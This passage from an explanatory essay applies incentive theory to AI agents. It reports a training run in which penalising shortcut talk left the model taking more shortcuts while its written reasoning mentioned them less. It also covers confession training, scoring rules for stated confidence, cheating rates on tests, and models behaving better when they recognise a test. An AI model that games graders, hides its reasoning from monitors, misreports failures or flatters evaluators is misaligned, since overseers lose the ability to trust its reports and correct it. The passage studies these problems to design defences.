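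An AI developer can also reward or penalize the wrong part of a model's work. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. For example, a model may plan to take a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well as the answer.

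According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning during training, while solutions with the features of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair measure of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it doesn't establish that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts.

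As in Prat's model, putting pressure on something closer to the agent's thinking made that thing less informative, but the parallel is loose. Prat's agent tries to look able by acting against its own diagnosis, which hides the diagnosis and gives the user worse work. The model in Google's run changed what it wrote but kept taking shortcuts. The pressure on it came from a direct penalty rather than from anyone's estimate of its ability, so it resembles Prendergast's pay rule more than a career concern. Training could also have produced the change without the model foreseeing how anyone would judge it.

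The two cases also call for different remedies. Prat's principal has to avoid looking, because whatever she sees will affect her opinion of the agent, but a developer can read a model's reasoning and keep it out of the reward. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Some pressure could still return if a developer repeatedly trained new versions and released only those whose reasoning looked clean.

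### Hiding opinions and waiting for results

The simplest remedy for yes-men is for the evaluator to keep her opinion to herself. In the earlier example of the worker estimating a project's length, the supervisor would lose nothing by doing this and would get a much more accurate estimate. In practice, a user's opinion often contains facts that the agent needs, so the user may have to share the facts and hold back her conclusion. If she can't, a contract like Ewerhart and Schmitz's could correct for what the agent has heard, and So and Imas found that just naming a conflict of interest removed most of its effect.

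Withholding the user's opinion does less to prevent an agent from conforming to what any sensible person would expect. Prat's agent doesn't know the user's opinion of the bug, but it still changes the database code because able agents are more likely to do so. In the earlier yes-or-no example, checking the answers helps, because the agent stops hiding a contrary signal once the truth is likely enough to come out.

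Checking work takes time, and one result is weak evidence of ability. If able agents succeed 90% of the time and weak ones 60%, an evaluator who starts at even odds needs roughly 13 verified results, on average, to become 95% sure that an able agent is able. If the success rates are 80% and 75%, she needs about 420. An AI agent may do 420 jobs in a day, but someone has to check whether each one succeeded, and a hidden security flaw may not appear for months.

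Judging an agent on results can also make other distortions worse. It gives Holmström's manager a reason to avoid projects that would reveal her ability, and it tempts experts to take easy cases. An evaluator can reduce the second problem by comparing each result with the usual success rate on similar tasks, so that an agent gains little by succeeding where nearly every agent does. The evaluator then has to measure difficulty herself, because an agent has a reason to exaggerate how hard its tasks are.

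### Scoring stated confidence

To discourage overconfidence, an evaluator can use a proper scoring rule, which rewards a forecaster most, on average, for stating her true belief. A common one charges a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated chance of success and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the true chance is p, the agent states q and the penalty has a weight of k, the expected penalty is

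k × [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²]

The agent can't change the first term, but it can make the second term zero by stating q = p. With k = 1, an agent that claims an 85% chance of success when its actual chance is 15% adds 0.49 to its expected penalty.

This works when the forecast has no other consequences. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that it can fail when the forecast affects what happens, or when the forecaster cares about the decision. Both conditions hold in the Confidence Game, where the agent's report decides whether it gets the task and its fee of 0.1.

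Suppose the user delegates whenever the agent states a chance of at least 60%, and charges the penalty on the tasks she delegates. If k is 0.3, the penalty is too weak, and the agent gains by claiming 60% whenever its true chance is between about 13% and 60%. If k is 1, the penalty is too strong, and the agent understates its confidence to avoid any task with less than about an 89% chance of success. The expected penalty cancels the fee for a task with a 60% chance of success only if k is about 0.42, and the agent then wants the same tasks that the user wants to give it.

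Choosing that weight requires knowing what the agent gains from being used, including any later work. The user must also be able to impose a penalty, which she cannot do in the Confidence Game.

She could also delegate a few tasks at random, whatever confidence the agent states. The agent could then no longer avoid evidence by claiming low confidence, because some of those tasks would be delegated anyway. In the earlier example, with 100 tasks and 50 of them hard, delegating one hard task in 20 would reduce the 12.5 she could gain from an honest agent by about 1.1, or 9%. The agent would still have an interest in the fee, so she would still need the right penalty.

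Developers are better placed than users to apply a scoring rule because, in training, they can check every result and make sure that the model's stated confidence affects only its score. Training this way should help most with honest error, which Barkan and colleagues' experiment suggests is a large part of models' overconfidence. It offers less protection if a later prompt tells the model to maximise its fees.

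### Rewarding admissions of failure

An agent that has failed needs a reason to admit it. In the earlier example, an evaluator who trusts every report raises an agent's perceived ability to 0.60 after an apparent success and lowers it to 0.20 after an admitted failure. Suppose she drops any agent she catches hiding a failure, leaving it with nothing. An agent then does better by admitting a failure only if she catches at least two-thirds of hidden failures. If she promises to treat agents that admit a failure as if their perceived ability were 0.40, she needs to catch only one-third. But keeping that promise means giving some agents more work than their records justify.

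OpenAI tried to avoid this trade-off by rewarding admissions separately. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a confession, an account of whether it had obeyed its instructions. A grader scored the confession only for honesty, and the score did not affect the answer's reward. A model that had cheated could therefore keep any reward from cheating and earn more by admitting it.

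In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it confessed. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. Joglekar and colleagues call the improvement from the training modest, so the untrained model must already have confessed fairly often when asked.

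A confession doesn't prevent the misconduct, and a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. A model that is honest in a separate confession may still mislead in its main report. OpenAI's later models still gave misleading reports in Smyth and colleagues' tests, but those were ordinary reports, so the tests don't show how the models would have responded if asked to confess.

The method also depends on the developer not using confessions against the model in training. This is hard to promise, just as it is hard for Prat's principal to promise not to look. A developer that finds a serious violation in a confession will want to train the model not to repeat it. If it penalises the answers the model confessed to, it gives the model a reason to confess less. It can reduce this risk by using confessions to find and fix flaws in its tasks and graders.

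### Deciding future use by independent tests

An organisation could choose agents by their results on outside tests rather than by how well they impress users. Flattery, confident language and polished reports would then win an agent no more work, unless they also swayed the test's graders. Tests can also cover honesty. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports on a comparison in which the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 25 scenarios, ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

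A buyer can act on a difference that large after a few dozen runs, but models with similar cheating rates are harder to rank. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs. In 100 runs, it would cheat about four times and GPT-6.2 Astra about once, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

Tests that decide future use also encourage efforts to raise the score itself, as with the teachers who teach to the test and the developers who tried many variants on a public leaderboard. A tester can limit this by keeping the tasks secret, replacing them often and counting every version a developer submits. Each of these measures makes testing more expensive or makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

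A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than on ordinary jobs. Checking a random sample of those jobs avoids this, because the model can't tell which ones will be checked. But someone has to do the checking, which means seeing users' private work.

### Why some stake in reputation is useful

If an agent's record had no effect on its future use, the agent would gain nothing by copying, flattering or hiding failures to look able. But the principal could no longer use records to choose better agents. In the example with success rates of 90% and 60%, replacing an agent after one failure raises the expected success rate on the next task only from 75% to about 77%. With records long enough to show which agents are able, the principal could raise it to 90%.

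A reputation can also discourage misconduct that nothing else punishes, such as bluffing in the Confidence Game. At the Fed, the newcomers who became quieter also seem to have prepared more. Performance pay, as in Gibbons and Murphy's contracts, can replace a weak career incentive, but it requires someone to measure performance, and the distortions are worst where nobody can measure it.

When a principal uses people's records to choose between them, she gives them a reason to care about those records. She may be able to avoid this with AI agents. A company can choose models by their verified results without telling the models that it does so, or putting their ratings in a prompt, or rewarding them in training for being chosen again. The developer then has the career concern. It can respond by building a better model, but it can also train the model to please whoever keeps the record, so the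 arrangement works only to the extent that flattery and concealment don't improve the record.
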